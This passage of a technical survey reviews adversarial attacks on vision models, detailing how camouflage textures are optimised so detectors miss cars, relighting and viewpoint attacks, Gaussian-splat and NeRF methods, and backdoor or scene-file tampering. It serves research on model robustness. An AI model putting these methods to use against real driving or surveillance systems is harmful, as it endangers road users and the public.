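| OpenCLIP | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

For OpenCLIP, random relighting caused about half of the total loss, though the relighting program may have caused some of that. GPT-4o rated how natural the images looked on a four-point scale. The originals scored 3.65, the randomly relit images for OpenCLIP 2.56 and the optimised ones 2.11. An older attack with artificial shadows also scored 2.11, which weakens the claim that the optimised lighting looks natural.

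The triangle was more effective, but its digital version doesn't quite behave like light. Zhao and colleagues blended a half-transparent coloured shape into the photograph, which can darken bright areas, whereas a torch can only brighten them. The models also ranked differently in the physical test. OpenAI CLIP was affected most in the digital test but was among the models that the real torch fooled less often. The physical tests used short videos from a phone on a tripod, so they don't show whether the attack would work with a moving camera.

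All of these recent lighting attacks work on flat photographs and search without gradients. According to *RenderBender*, few lighting attacks use differentiable renderers because researchers lack tools that control light realistically across a whole scene.

### Gloss and reflectance

Liu and colleagues suggested "adversarial materials" as future work because their renderer handles only matte surfaces. Recent work models materials more fully but seldom optimises them. *R-PGA* (2026), a method for designing vehicle patterns, stores metallic and roughness values for each small piece of the object but puts the adversarial pattern in the albedo. It models gloss to separate the paint's own colour from the lighting in the source photographs, so that the pattern still works when the light changes.

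*MOBA* (2025) uses material to attack LiDAR detectors. It is a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a chosen trigger later causes errors. The trigger is a material that reflects laser pulses strongly, selected with a BRDF model so that the signal stays strong at different angles and distances. Because the detector was trained to respond to that material, the attack doesn't show that gloss alone can fool an untampered model. There appears to be no published attack from 2025 or 2026 that optimises an object's gloss through a differentiable renderer and then tests a manufactured version.

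## How are adversarial textures for vehicles optimised?

Researchers optimise vehicle patterns in a loop. They render a patterned car, paste it into an image from a driving simulator, run a detector on the result, and change the pattern to lower the detector's confidence that a car is there. Since 2019 they have improved the renderer, the way the software stores the pattern and the handling of gradients, but the loop is much the same. In one simulated comparison, the detector's average precision was 53% with a pattern from 2021 and 2% with one from 2025.

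### The common loop

The background usually comes from CARLA, which is built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. CARLA supplies a street scene I containing a car, along with the camera's position. A differentiable renderer draws the same car from the same position with the adversarial texture, giving an image O. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, combine the two as

I_adv = m · O + (1 − m) · I

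where the mask m is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of I_adv with respect to O is simply m, so only pixels on the car contribute to the texture's gradient. An earlier method had added the rendered pixels to the original car's pixels, which made the optimisation hard to settle.

Most of these methods attack YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and paint a virtual Audi E-Tron. Their losses differ in detail. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, give each predicted box a score s, which is its IoU with the true box, times its confidence that it contains an object, times its probability for "car". The loss is

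L = −log(1 − s), for the box with the highest s

If the best box has an IoU of 0.9, an object confidence of 0.9 and a car probability of 0.95, their product s is 0.77 and the loss, −ln(1 − s), is 1.47. The slope of the loss, 1/(1 − s), is 4.3. When s has dropped to 0.2, the slope is only 1.25, so the views in which the detector still finds the car easily have the most influence on the pattern. A second term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the pattern smooth. FCA trains on 12,500 images and RAUCA on 40,960, and both use each image five times.

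### From an imitated renderer to a painted mesh

Yang Zhang and colleagues made CAMOU (2019) without a differentiable renderer. They trained a network to imitate the simulator and detector together, then optimised a small repeating pattern through that network. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues rebuilt CAMOU for *ACTIVE* (2023) and tested it in Unreal Engine, where it lowered YOLOv3's AP@0.5 from 90.7% to 59.2%. But a pattern of random colours lowered it to 70.0%, and an unoptimised camouflage pattern lowered it to 60.3%, so the optimisation contributed little.

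FCA replaced the imitation with the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which gives a direct gradient for the texture. It also painted the whole body except the glass, tyres and lights. Its predecessor, DAS, had used the same renderer but painted only the roof, bonnet and doors, so the pattern was hidden from some angles. Wang and colleagues found that YOLOv5 correctly detected the plain car in 92% of simulated images. The share fell to 73% with DAS, 61% when they extended DAS to the whole body, and 32% with FCA. Coverage therefore accounts for about 12 points of the improvement over DAS, and the new loss and the other changes account for about 28.

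These results depended on FCA's simple renderer, which leaves out shadows and reflections. When Suryanto and colleagues applied the finished FCA texture to the car in Unreal Engine, YOLOv3's average precision rose from 52% to 92%, close to the 99.6% for a plain car. Reflections on the metallic paint hid much of the pattern.

### Keeping the scene's lighting

*DTA* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, addressed this problem. It trains a network on simulator images of one car in many flat colours. Given a picture of the plain car and a new texture, the network predicts how the textured car would look in the same light. Like other learned renderers, the network supplies gradients.

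For ACTIVE, the group found that the network needed to produce only two numbers per pixel and colour channel, a multiplier a and an offset b:

pixel = a · t + b

where t is the texture's colour at that point. This is the turtle's Mx + b again, with a network estimating the terms from a picture. With invented numbers, a shaded door might have a = 0.4 and b = 0.05, so a mid-grey texture (t = 0.5) appears as 0.25. On a bonnet reflecting the sky, a might be 0.3 and b 0.6. Going from black to white paint would then change the pixel only from 0.6 to 0.9, and the small gradient would tell the optimiser that paint has little effect there. The simpler network needed nine training colours where DTA had used 50, which cut training from 20.4 hours to 3.7 with almost no loss of accuracy.

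DTA's pattern also weakened in the test where FCA's failed, but far less. YOLOv3's average precision rose from 17% in DTA's own pipeline to 42% in Unreal Engine. Suryanto and colleagues attribute this gap to how DTA projects the pattern, which is inaccurate on curved surfaces.

### One pattern for many cars

ACTIVE solved the projection problem with tri-planar mapping, a computer graphics technique that projects a repeating pattern onto an object from three perpendicular directions. For each pixel, the program uses the camera's depth image to work out the surface point's position and which way the surface faces. It then picks the axis closest to that direction and looks up the colour using the point's coordinates along the other two axes.

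Suppose a point on a bonnet lies at x = 1.3, y = 2.7 and z = 0.9 metres. Because the surface there faces almost straight up, the program ignores z. If the pattern repeats every metre, x and y wrap around to 0.3 and 0.7, which correspond to column 19 and row 44 of ACTIVE's 64 × 64 pattern. This calculation doesn't depend on any particular car's UV map, so Suryanto and colleagues could optimise one pattern on five cars at once and apply it to five others.

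ACTIVE lowered YOLOv3's average precision to 19.5% on the Audi, against 33.3% for DTA, and to 22.6% on the five new cars, against 32.2% for DTA. Tri-planar mapping was only part of the reason. ACTIVE also randomly changes the size, position, brightness and contrast of each rendered image before detection, as in EOT. Average precision was 60% with neither addition, 44% with the mapping alone, 39% with the random changes alone, and 22% with both.

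ACTIVE also changed the loss to lower the highest score for any class, so that the detector finds no object at all. If the loss lowers only the "car" probability, the detector can still detect the car but label it as something else. An optional term pulls the pattern's colours towards the most common colours in the background. This makes the car look less garish but weakens the attack. Adding the term to the version with smoothing raised the detector's average precision from 20% to 28%.

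### Weather

RAUCA returned to the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which places a texture on the car accurately, and added a DTA-style network that multiplies and offsets the rendered pixels to match the scene. Zhou and colleagues also collected CARLA images under 16 conditions, combining four sun heights with four fog densities. They tested the two changes separately and together. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision.

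| Renderer | One weather condition | Sixteen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh renderer alone | 60% | 64% |
| With the weather network | 42% | 30% |

Varied weather helped only when the renderer could apply its effects to the car. Otherwise the optimiser used images of a brightly lit car pasted into fog, which Zhou and colleagues suspect pushed the pattern in the wrong direction. Sampling more conditions, as EOT requires, is useful only if the renderer shows how they change the object's appearance.

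### Three ways to store a pattern

| Storage | Used by | Works on other cars? | Loss in printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours for each mesh face | DAS, FCA, first RAUCA | No | Converting the colours to a flat image distorts them |
| UV image | Later RAUCA, GCAC | No | Little, if every piece goes in its place |
| Repeating pattern projected from three axes | ACTIVE | Yes | Position and stretching differ from the simulation |

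The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer stores a small block of colours for each triangle, and FCA optimises those colours. Printing them requires converting the blocks into a flat UV image, which stretches and reshapes them. No gradient passes through this conversion, so the optimisation cannot correct for the resulting distortion.

Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, therefore rebuilt RAUCA to optimise the UV image itself. Sending gradients back to the image was not enough, because the renderer filled each triangle's block from a limited set of points in the image. The points in between kept their initial random noise, which would have been printed on the car. The new version instead distributes every point of the UV image among the nearest entries in the block, so that every point can receive a gradient.

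This repair had a smaller effect than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Averaged over six detectors, average precision fell from 9.1% to 8.2% with the repair, and from 17% to 8.2% with a smaller but better set of training images. The new set replaced one of the two night-time sun positions, which CARLA renders as equally dark, with a daytime one. It also varied the camera positions and gave the car the finish of a sticker instead of car paint.

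A repeating pattern has far fewer colours to adjust (256 in the rebuilt CAMOU and DTA, and 4,096 in ACTIVE), but it is the hardest to apply as simulated. Zhou and colleagues enlarged these patterns, printed repeated copies and covered model cars with them, so a given patch may not have landed where it was during optimisation. To allow for this, ACTIVE randomly shifts and rescales the pattern during optimisation. Slanted panels cause a further mismatch, because projection stretches the pattern by 1/cos θ on a surface tilted by θ from the chosen axis (1.41 times at 45 degrees), whereas a printed sheet keeps its proportions.

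*CNCA* (2024) instead generates the texture with a text-to-image model and optimises a set of numbers given to the model along with the text prompt. This gives the user some control over how the pattern looks.

### Uneven and conflicting gradients

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the gradient from the renderer is processed, without changing the renderer's realism. Its method, GCAC, corrects two problems that arise when one texture has to work from many views.

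One fault is uneven sampling. For example, a patch of 12 × 12 texture points on a car door might fill 12 × 12 pixels from 5 metres. Each pixel samples one point, so a single view updates all 144. From 15 metres, the patch fills only 4 × 4 pixels. If each pixel still samples one point, the view updates 16 points and leaves 128 unchanged.

Suppose the whole patch needs to look brighter from a distance, and the optimiser brightens only the 16 points that the renderer samples, each by 0.09. Up close, these points look like isolated specks. From 15 metres, a real camera would average the nine points under each pixel, so each pixel would brighten by only 0.01. The renderer samples only the altered point under each pixel, so its pixels would brighten by the full 0.09.

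GCAC copies each updated point's gradient to neighbours that received none, within a set radius. In the example, a radius of 1.5 points reaches all nine points in each block, and the whole patch brightens by 0.09. Too large a radius would spread the gradient to unrelated parts of the car. The mipmapping described earlier would also reach all nine points but give each a ninth of the gradient. Copying gives each point the full gradient, which also increases the influence of distant views.

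The other fault is conflict between views. GCAC ranks the views in a batch by loss, starting with the one where the attack is going worst. From each later gradient it subtracts whatever lies along the earlier ones, then averages the results. For two views and two texture points, let the gradients be

g₁ = (2, 0) for the harder view, and g₂ = (−1, 1) for the easier one

Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5). A small step of size η against it lowers the first view's loss by 1.0η and leaves the second's unchanged. GCAC instead replaces g₂ with

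g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1)

and the average becomes (1, 0.5). The same step now lowers the first view's loss by 2.0η but raises the second's by 0.5η. The procedure does not remove the conflict. It settles it in favour of the view where the detector still finds the car.

Copying gradients was a more effective correction than reordering. Copying alone lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 11.8% to 3.5%, reordering alone lowered it to 8.6%, and using both lowered it to 2.2%. Copying made each step take 18% longer, and reordering about 5% longer.

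According to *R-PGA*, GRAC (also 2025) models how light interacts with the surface and gives gradients different weights to make the pattern more robust. *R-PGA* itself replaces the mesh with Gaussian splats. *TACO* (2024) applies the loop to trucks and adds a second network that makes the rendered truck look more realistic. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026) still uses the loop and the same pasting formula, with a BRDF-based renderer and several detectors at once, so it has to resolve conflicts between detectors as well as between views.

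### How large are the gains?

Three of the papers tested several patterns on YOLOv3 in CARLA. The table gives the detector's AP@0.5 for the car, and a dash means the paper did not test that pattern.

| Pattern | Suryanto and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues, first RAUCA paper | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 70.0% | 90.2% |
| Random colours | 70.0% | 62.3% | – |
| CAMOU | 59.2% | – | – |
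| FCA | 76.9% | 55.5% | 52.6% |
| DTA | 33.3% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| ACTIVE | 19.5% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| RAUCA | – | 30.4% | 13.2% |
| GCAC | – | – | 2.2% |

Each group's method came first in its own test, but DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA rank in the same order wherever they appear together. The older results are less consistent. FCA did worse than random colours in one test and slightly better than DTA in another.

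The figures can't be compared across columns because they depend heavily on the weather, camera positions and surface finish. For example, when the two RAUCA papers tested ACTIVE's pattern in weather that the optimiser had not used, YOLOv3's average precision was 59% in the first paper and 18% in the second. The second paper gave the cars a sticker finish and used different views. The views probably explain part of the drop, since average precision on the plain car also fell, from 81% to 59%.

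Averages over viewing angles also make the attacks look more effective than they are at low angles, which matter most for driving because cameras on other cars look almost horizontally. With GCAC, the detector's average precision was 12.5% when the camera was level with the car and zero from 15 degrees upwards. With RAUCA, it was 38.7% at car level, almost three times its average across angles. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at car level to the tyres, which the patterns don't cover and which are most visible from low down. Steep angles are more relevant to drones and surveillance cameras, but from 60 degrees the detector's average precision was only 45% even on the plain car.

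### Tests on model cars

All the physical tests these papers describe in detail used toys or scale models. In the table, the FCA rows give the share of photographs in which the detector correctly found the car, and the other rows give AP@0.5.

| Method | Object | Photos per pattern | Detector | Plain car | Patterned car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Toy car | 144 | YOLOv5 | 100% | 65% |
| FCA | Toy car | 144 | Mask R-CNN | 97% | 29% |
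| ACTIVE | 3D-printed Tesla Model 3, 1:10 | 240 | YOLOv3 | 91% | 9% |
| RAUCA | Audi E-Tron, 1:12 | 432, plus 120 in artificial fog | YOLOv3 | 77% | 20% |
| RAUCA, end-to-end | Audi E-Tron, 1:12 | 576 | YOLOv3 | 86% | 30% |

Liang and colleagues put GCAC's pattern on a 1:24-scale model Audi and photographed it from three elevations and three distances, but they do not say how many photographs they took. As in simulation, the attack was weakest from low angles.

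The choice of angles probably helped the other patterns too. For the end-to-end RAUCA, Zhou and colleagues photographed each model from 24 directions, at two distances and four elevations, in sunlight, shadow and darkness. Three of the four elevations were 30 degrees or higher. The first RAUCA pattern did better on the model car (20%) than in simulation (30%), which its designers attributed to easier viewpoints.

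None of these groups photographed a car with a random pattern. In simulation, random colours alone lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 8 to 21 points, so unusual paint may account for some of the effect on the models.

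## What do neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting add?

Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting let a designer start from photographs of a real object instead of a hand-made 3D model. Both represent a scene as soft, semi-transparent matter, so a pixel changes gradually when the matter moves, which avoids most of the edge problem with meshes. However, both can also store colours that depend on the viewing angle, so an optimiser can create patterns that ordinary paint could not reproduce.

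### Adding up colour along a ray

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a learned function that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density τ. The density measures how strongly the point blocks light. To colour a pixel, the program sends a ray from the camera through the pixel, samples points along the ray and adds up their colours. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, use the standard sum

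C = Σᵢ Tᵢ · αᵢ · cᵢ, where αᵢ = 1 − exp(−τᵢδᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the distance from sample i to the next one, αᵢ is the share of light that sample i blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets past all the samples in front of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ray meets two samples one unit apart, with a black background behind them. The front sample has a density of 0.51 and a brightness of 0.9, and the back one has a density of 1.61 and a brightness of 0.2. They block 40% and 80% of the light that reaches them. The front sample lets 60% through, so

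C = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.096 = 0.456

The derivatives of the pixel with respect to the two brightnesses are their weights, 0.40 and 0.48. The derivative with respect to the front density is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.16) = 0.444, because extra density at the front adds bright material and hides some of the dark material behind it. An object's outline in a NeRF grows as nearly empty points become denser, so the pixel changes smoothly, whereas on a mesh the pixel jumps when an edge passes its centre.

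Backpropagating through a neural radiance field takes a lot of memory. Rendering a 400 × 400 pixel image with 128 samples per ray takes about 20 million network evaluations, and backpropagation must store the intermediate results of all of them. Dong and colleagues found that this would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, so they optimised without gradients even though their renderer could supply them.

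### Blending projected Gaussians

3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) replaces the network with a long list of soft blobs. Each has a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ that sets its size, stretch and orientation, an opacity o, and a set of colour coefficients. Its strength at a point x is

exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The renderer projects each blob onto the image, where it becomes a flat Gaussian with centre m and covariance S. At pixel p it blocks a share of the light equal to

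α = o · exp(−½ (p − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (p − m))

The program then blends the blobs from front to back with the same weights as in a NeRF. If the two samples above were splats instead, the pixel's value would still be 0.456.

A round splat with an opacity of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels blocks 80% of the light at its centre, 49% two pixels away and 11% four pixels away. If it moves a tenth of a pixel towards a pixel whose centre is two pixels away, the share it blocks there rises by about 2.4 percentage points. One kind of jump remains because the blending depends on the order of the splats. If the two splats in the example swapped places, the pixel would drop from 0.456 to 0.232, and the gradient would not reflect that drop. Attacks that change only colours avoid this problem because the splats stay where they are.

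### Starting from photographs

To capture an object, someone photographs it from many sides, and software works out the camera's position for each picture. A program then adjusts the network or the splats until the rendered pixels match the photographed ones. This fitting requires the derivative of each pixel with respect to the scene's parameters. An attack can reuse those derivatives with a different loss, based on the vision model's error instead of the difference between the rendered and photographed pixels.

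Dong and colleagues captured each real object from 100 phone photographs, with white paper under it to simplify the background. Earlier searches for misleading poses, such as those of Alcorn and colleagues, needed digital models that might not match any real object. With a captured object, a researcher can find a misleading view in simulation and then photograph the real object from that view.

A capture records the object under the lighting present when it was photographed, and neither a plain NeRF nor plain Gaussian splatting separates the surface color from that lighting. The capture is also unreliable wherever the photographs give little coverage.

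### Searching for misleading viewpoints

ViewFool leaves the object alone and looks for camera positions from which a classifier misreads it, so its products are adversarial views rather than adversarial objects. The search covers three camera angles and three shifts. Dong and colleagues did not look for the single worst view. They optimised a probability distribution p over views, v, to maximise

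E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p)

where R is the NeRF renderer, f the classifier, L the loss for the true label y, and H the entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink towards one point. A wide region is more useful for two reasons. Nobody can hold a camera at an exact position, and a flaw in the NeRF's picture might fool the classifier from one spot but is unlikely to do so from a whole range of them.

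The optimiser needs only the loss for each rendered view. If it samples one camera 10 degrees to the left of the current centre, with a loss of 3, and another 10 degrees to the right, with a loss of 1, the loss-weighted average offset is (3 × (−10) + 1 × 10) / 2 = −10, so the centre moves left. The real method samples 50 views at each of 100 steps.

Dong and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, on 100 digital objects. They built a NeRF of each object and could compare images rendered from the NeRF with images of the original object. Any wrong label counted as a successful attack.

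| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, NeRF picture | 54% | 48% |
| Drawn from the optimised region, NeRF picture | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of the region, NeRF picture | 98% | 92% |
| Same view, original model | 91% | 88% |

The classifiers misclassified about a fifth of the ordinary views used to build the NeRFs and about half of the random views. The search raised the error rate by about 35 percentage points over the already high rate for random views. The entropy term widened the spread of compass directions from about 5 to 22 degrees. It also reduced the difference in error rate between the NeRF and the original 3D model, from 14 percentage points to 4 for ViT-B/16.

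For the physical test, they filmed eight real objects from around the predicted view and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 misclassified seven of the eight objects in most frames. It was wrong in every frame for a toy school bus, a keyboard, a shoe and one of two model warplanes, in 99 frames for a French loaf, in 95 for a pineapple and in 81 for the other warplane. It never misclassified the eighth object, an orange, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side.

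The group also published ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 images rendered from the misleading regions. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, and none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. A follow-up, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), criticises ViewFool for being too slow to use in training and for using a single-peaked distribution, which cannot cover several separate regions of misleading views.

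### A car that hides its neighbours

In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) used a NeRF to design an object, not just to view one. (Another 2023 paper with the same name is about altering car shapes.) They attacked detectors that use only cameras to draw 3D boxes around objects on a road, and did not attack laser scanners.

Li and colleagues started with Lift3D, a program that generates realistic cars as NeRFs. It uses separate codes for a car's shape and texture, so they could fix the shape and optimise only the texture. At each step they placed the car at a random position and angle on the road, rendered it, and pasted it into a photograph from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. Rendering requires sampling only the part of each ray inside the car's bounding box, which saves much of the computation.

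The loss was −log(1 − P), where P is the detector's confidence, applied to every box the detector proposed. The optimiser therefore searched for a car that lowered the detector's confidence in everything around it, including objects it didn't touch or cover. Training used 700 scenes and testing used 150 others. The table gives the mean average precision (average precision averaged over object classes) of one detector, BEVDet.

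| What they pasted into the images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.307 |
| An ordinary car | 0.234 |
| A car with an adversarial front, side or rear | 0.148 to 0.151 |
| A fully adversarial car | 0.132 |

The ordinary car accounts for about two-fifths of the total drop in score. It blocks the view of other objects, and Li and colleagues did not add it to the ground-truth labels, so correct detections of it counted as false alarms. The texture caused the drop from 0.234 to 0.132. Texturing only one part of the car had most of the effect of texturing all of it.

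The full pattern lowered the precision of all six detectors they tested, by 43% to 61%, but they report the ordinary-car control only for BEVDet. Their finding that the attack worked at every position and angle also calls for caution, because their threshold for success was a 30% fall and an ordinary car caused a 24% fall on average. The effect was stronger when the car was near or side-on and so filled more of the image.

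Li and colleagues acknowledge that the car's lighting does not match the scenes they pasted it into, and that people could easily spot the pattern. They show a real-world reproduction in a video but give no detection rates for it in the paper.

### Printing a reconstructed object

A NeRF represents an object's shape as a density field, but a 3D printer needs a surface. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents TT3D, a method that builds a NeRF from a few photographs and then extracts a mesh from it. During the attack, nvdiffrast renders the mesh, and part of the NeRF still stores the mesh's colours.

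That part consists of a grid of feature values that fills the space around the object and a small network that turns the features at each vertex into a colour. Huang and colleagues optimise the grid and the network instead of changing the vertex colours one by one. They also let the vertices move, but penalise roughness and large departures from the original surface.

Storing colours indirectly makes speckled patterns harder to create. Suppose two neighbouring surface points take their brightness from the same two grid corners, A and B. The first point has brightness 0.75A + 0.25B and the second 0.65A + 0.35B. If the classifier's gradient is +1 (brighter) at the first point and −1 (darker) at the second, the gradients for A and B are only 0.10 and −0.10. If it is +1 at both points, they are 1.40 and 0.60. The gradients for fine noise therefore nearly cancel, while those for broad changes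 add up. The real grid has several resolutions, so it can still store some fine detail.

Huang and colleagues optimised 100 objects to make the classifier ResNet-101 give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, and rendered each object from 100 random viewpoints. A view counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen label. The table compares TT3D with a version of *MeshAdv* that changes vertex colours and positions directly.

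| What the optimiser changed | ResNet-101, attacked | Ten other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex colours and positions | 99.9% | 1% to 9% |
| Network and positions | 57% | 23% to 56% |
| Grid and positions | 81% | 37% to 81% |
| Grid, network and positions (TT3D) | 89% | 52% to 89% |

The direct method was better against the attacked classifier but nearly useless against the others. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the mesh has a huge number of separate colours. But the comparison doesn't isolate the NeRF's contribution, because they put no limit on colour changes in the direct method, while TT3D had to keep its pictures close to the originals. A direct method with a smoothness penalty on its colours might also have worked better against the other classifiers.

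Moving the vertices added little. It lowered the success rate on ResNet-101 from 92% to 89% and raised it on the other classifiers, usually by less than 7 points. Changing the shape alone hardly ever produced the chosen label.

The finished objects also kept much of their effect in software not used in the optimisation. ResNet-101 gave the chosen label in 84% of pictures from Blender and 61% of those from MeshLab, another 3D program. Huang and colleagues report no significant loss between renderers, which is hard to reconcile with the 28-point fall in MeshLab. Still, the result is far better than *MeshAdv*'s in Mitsuba.

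They then printed 20 objects in full colour, ten designed against ResNet-101 and ten against DenseNet-121, and circled each with a phone for about 20 seconds on three backgrounds. The classifier each object was designed against gave the chosen label in 76% to 92% of frames, although the optimisation had used only a white background. This is a much broader physical test than the 2017 one with two objects, and the success rates are similar to the turtle's 82%.

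### When colour depends on the viewpoint

Tianrui Lou and colleagues introduced splatting to the design of vehicle patterns with PGA in 2025. According to *R-PGA*, the same group's 2026 extension, PGA reconstructs a whole scene as Gaussians and uses a mask so that the attack changes only those on the target's surface. PGA also deals with Gaussians that hide one another, and adds pixel perturbations that work against the pattern during optimisation to make the pattern more robust.

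PGA inherited a flaw from ordinary splatting. Each Gaussian stores its colour as spherical-harmonic coefficients, so the colour can vary with the viewing direction. This helps reproduce highlights and reflections, but in an attack it lets the optimiser give one spot on the car different colours in different views.

Suppose a Gaussian on a car door has brightness a + b · sin θ, where θ is the camera's angle to the left or right of straight on, and that a starts at 0.5 and b at 0. The detector's loss would fall if the spot became brighter from θ = 45° and darker from θ = −45°, with slopes of −1 and +1. With a single paint colour, the two slopes cancel and the brightness doesn't change. But the gradient for b is (−1) × 0.71 + 1 × (−0.71) = −1.41. A step of size 0.1 raises b to 0.14, which gives the spot a brightness of 0.6 from the first angle and 0.4 from the second.

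The simulated attack has improved in both views. Printing the pattern requires a single colour, however, and the average of the two is the original 0.5. The improvement came entirely from a colour difference between views, which paint cannot reproduce. Without the constraint that all views share one surface, the simulation overestimates how well the printed attack will work.

*R-PGA* restores the constraint by optimising only the albedo, which is the same from every viewpoint. It computes each Gaussian's colour from the rendering equation, using its BRDF, the direction it faces and a panoramic image of the surrounding light. The appearance can still change with the viewpoint, as gloss does. Because the light is separate from the albedo, the optimiser can also vary the lighting during the attack.

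Separating paint from light is uncertain. Paint with an albedo of 0.4 under full light looks the same as paint with an albedo of 0.8 under half the light, and only pictures that show the surface at different angles or with different reflections help to tell them apart. When Lou and colleagues tried the separation on the entire scene, the reconstruction collapsed because too few photographs covered the scene's outer parts. They therefore reconstruct only the car as Gaussians. For the background, they use an image-translation network that relights the original photograph to match the new lighting.

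This hybrid still relies on simulators. *R-PGA* criticises CARLA as unrealistic but trains its background network on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images. In the main experiments, it also reconstructs the car from CARLA images for a fair comparison with other methods. The test set for each pattern has 4,320 images, covering six weather conditions, four distances, ten camera elevations from level to directly overhead, and 18 compass directions.

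The table gives AP@0.5 for YOLOv3, the detector used to optimise the patterns, and the average over YOLOv3 and five other detectors. For the plain car, these were 52.5% and 61.3%.

| Version | YOLOv3 | Average of six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| PGA | 3.2% | 15.7% |
| *R-PGA* without relightable Gaussians | 8.2% | 12.6% |
| *R-PGA* without background relighting | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| *R-PGA* without hard-view sampling | 6.5% | 9.7% |
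| Full *R-PGA* | 2.3% | 6.8% |

Removing the relightable Gaussians weakens the attack most, which fits the explanation about inconsistent colours. But that change removes both the single albedo and the varied lighting on the car, so the ablation can't show which matters more. PGA's result fits the explanation less well. With view-dependent colours, it brought YOLOv3 down to 3.2%, almost as low as the full *R-PGA* method. The advantage of *R-PGA* in this test is therefore mostly on detectors that neither method attacked directly. A printed version on a toy car was also effective, though much less so than in simulation.

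### Sampling the hardest views

Lou and colleagues noticed that patterns from three earlier methods failed at similar camera angles. They concluded that some views are hard for any pattern, because of the car's shape and the parts the pattern doesn't cover. EOT doesn't give these views extra weight, so gradients from easy views can dominate early on and lead the optimiser to a pattern that never works in the hard ones.

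Their remedy divides the possible combinations of elevation, direction, distance and lighting into bins and keeps a difficulty score s for each. All scores start at a high value such as 10, so that the optimiser tries every bin. When it draws bin i and measures a loss Lᵢ, it updates the score to

sᵢ ← μ · sᵢ + (1 − μ) · Lᵢ

with μ = 0.5. It chooses the next bins with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

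where τ is now a temperature, set to 1, and not a density. With two bins whose scores are 2 and 0.5, it would draw the harder one 82% of the time.

*R-PGA* includes a proof that this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent on the log-sum-exp function

J = τ · log Σᵢ exp(Lᵢ/τ)

which is a smooth stand-in for the largest loss. The gradient of J is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, with weights

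wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/τ)

These weights have the same form as the sampling probabilities, but they contain the current losses Lᵢ instead of the stored scores sᵢ that the algorithm uses. The proof swaps one for the other without comment. The equivalence is exact only if the difference sᵢ − Lᵢ is the same in every bin.

In practice the scores lag behind the current losses. The pattern changes at every step, but a bin's score changes only when the optimiser draws that bin, and then it moves only halfway to the new loss. Suppose two bins both have a loss of 0.5, but their scores are still 1.5 and 0.5. The log-sum-exp gradient would weight them equally, but the algorithm draws the first 73% of the time. The mismatch is greatest at the start. A bin that has been drawn once, with a loss of 0.5, has a score of 5.25, while a bin that has not been drawn still has a score of 10 and is about 115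 times as likely to be drawn next.

Lou and colleagues chose the lag to measure which views stay difficult over time instead of reacting to one step. The heuristic is sensible, and removing the sampling weakened the attack, raising the detector's average precision from 6.8% to 9.7%, but the theorem doesn't explain why it works. Even an exact equivalence would give a weak guarantee about the worst view, because J can exceed the largest loss by up to τ times the logarithm of the number of bins. With 500 bins and τ = 1, this gap can reach 6.2, while the detector's confidence on a single image cannot exceed 1.

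### Tampering with the scene file

View-dependent colour is a problem when someone wants to print the result, but an attacker can use it when the target is the digital scene itself. Developers increasingly use splatted scenes to train and test robots and self-driving systems. Some download the scene files from public websites, so an attacker could alter a file without making anything physical.

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, describe two attacks of this kind. The first, CLOAK, tampers with the images used to build the splats. The researchers rendered a car from 210 angles. The car had its normal appearance in 110 views, a road texture in 80 overhead views, and the appearance of a stop sign in 20 views from behind. Fitting stored all three appearances in the same Gaussians, each visible from the directions where it had been used.

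The detector YOLOv8 then missed the car in 78 of the 80 overhead views. It found the car in only 80 of the 110 normal views, so it was unreliable to begin with. Hull and colleagues also report no result for the unaltered car from overhead, an angle from which detectors often miss ordinary cars. The texture may therefore not have caused all 78 misses.

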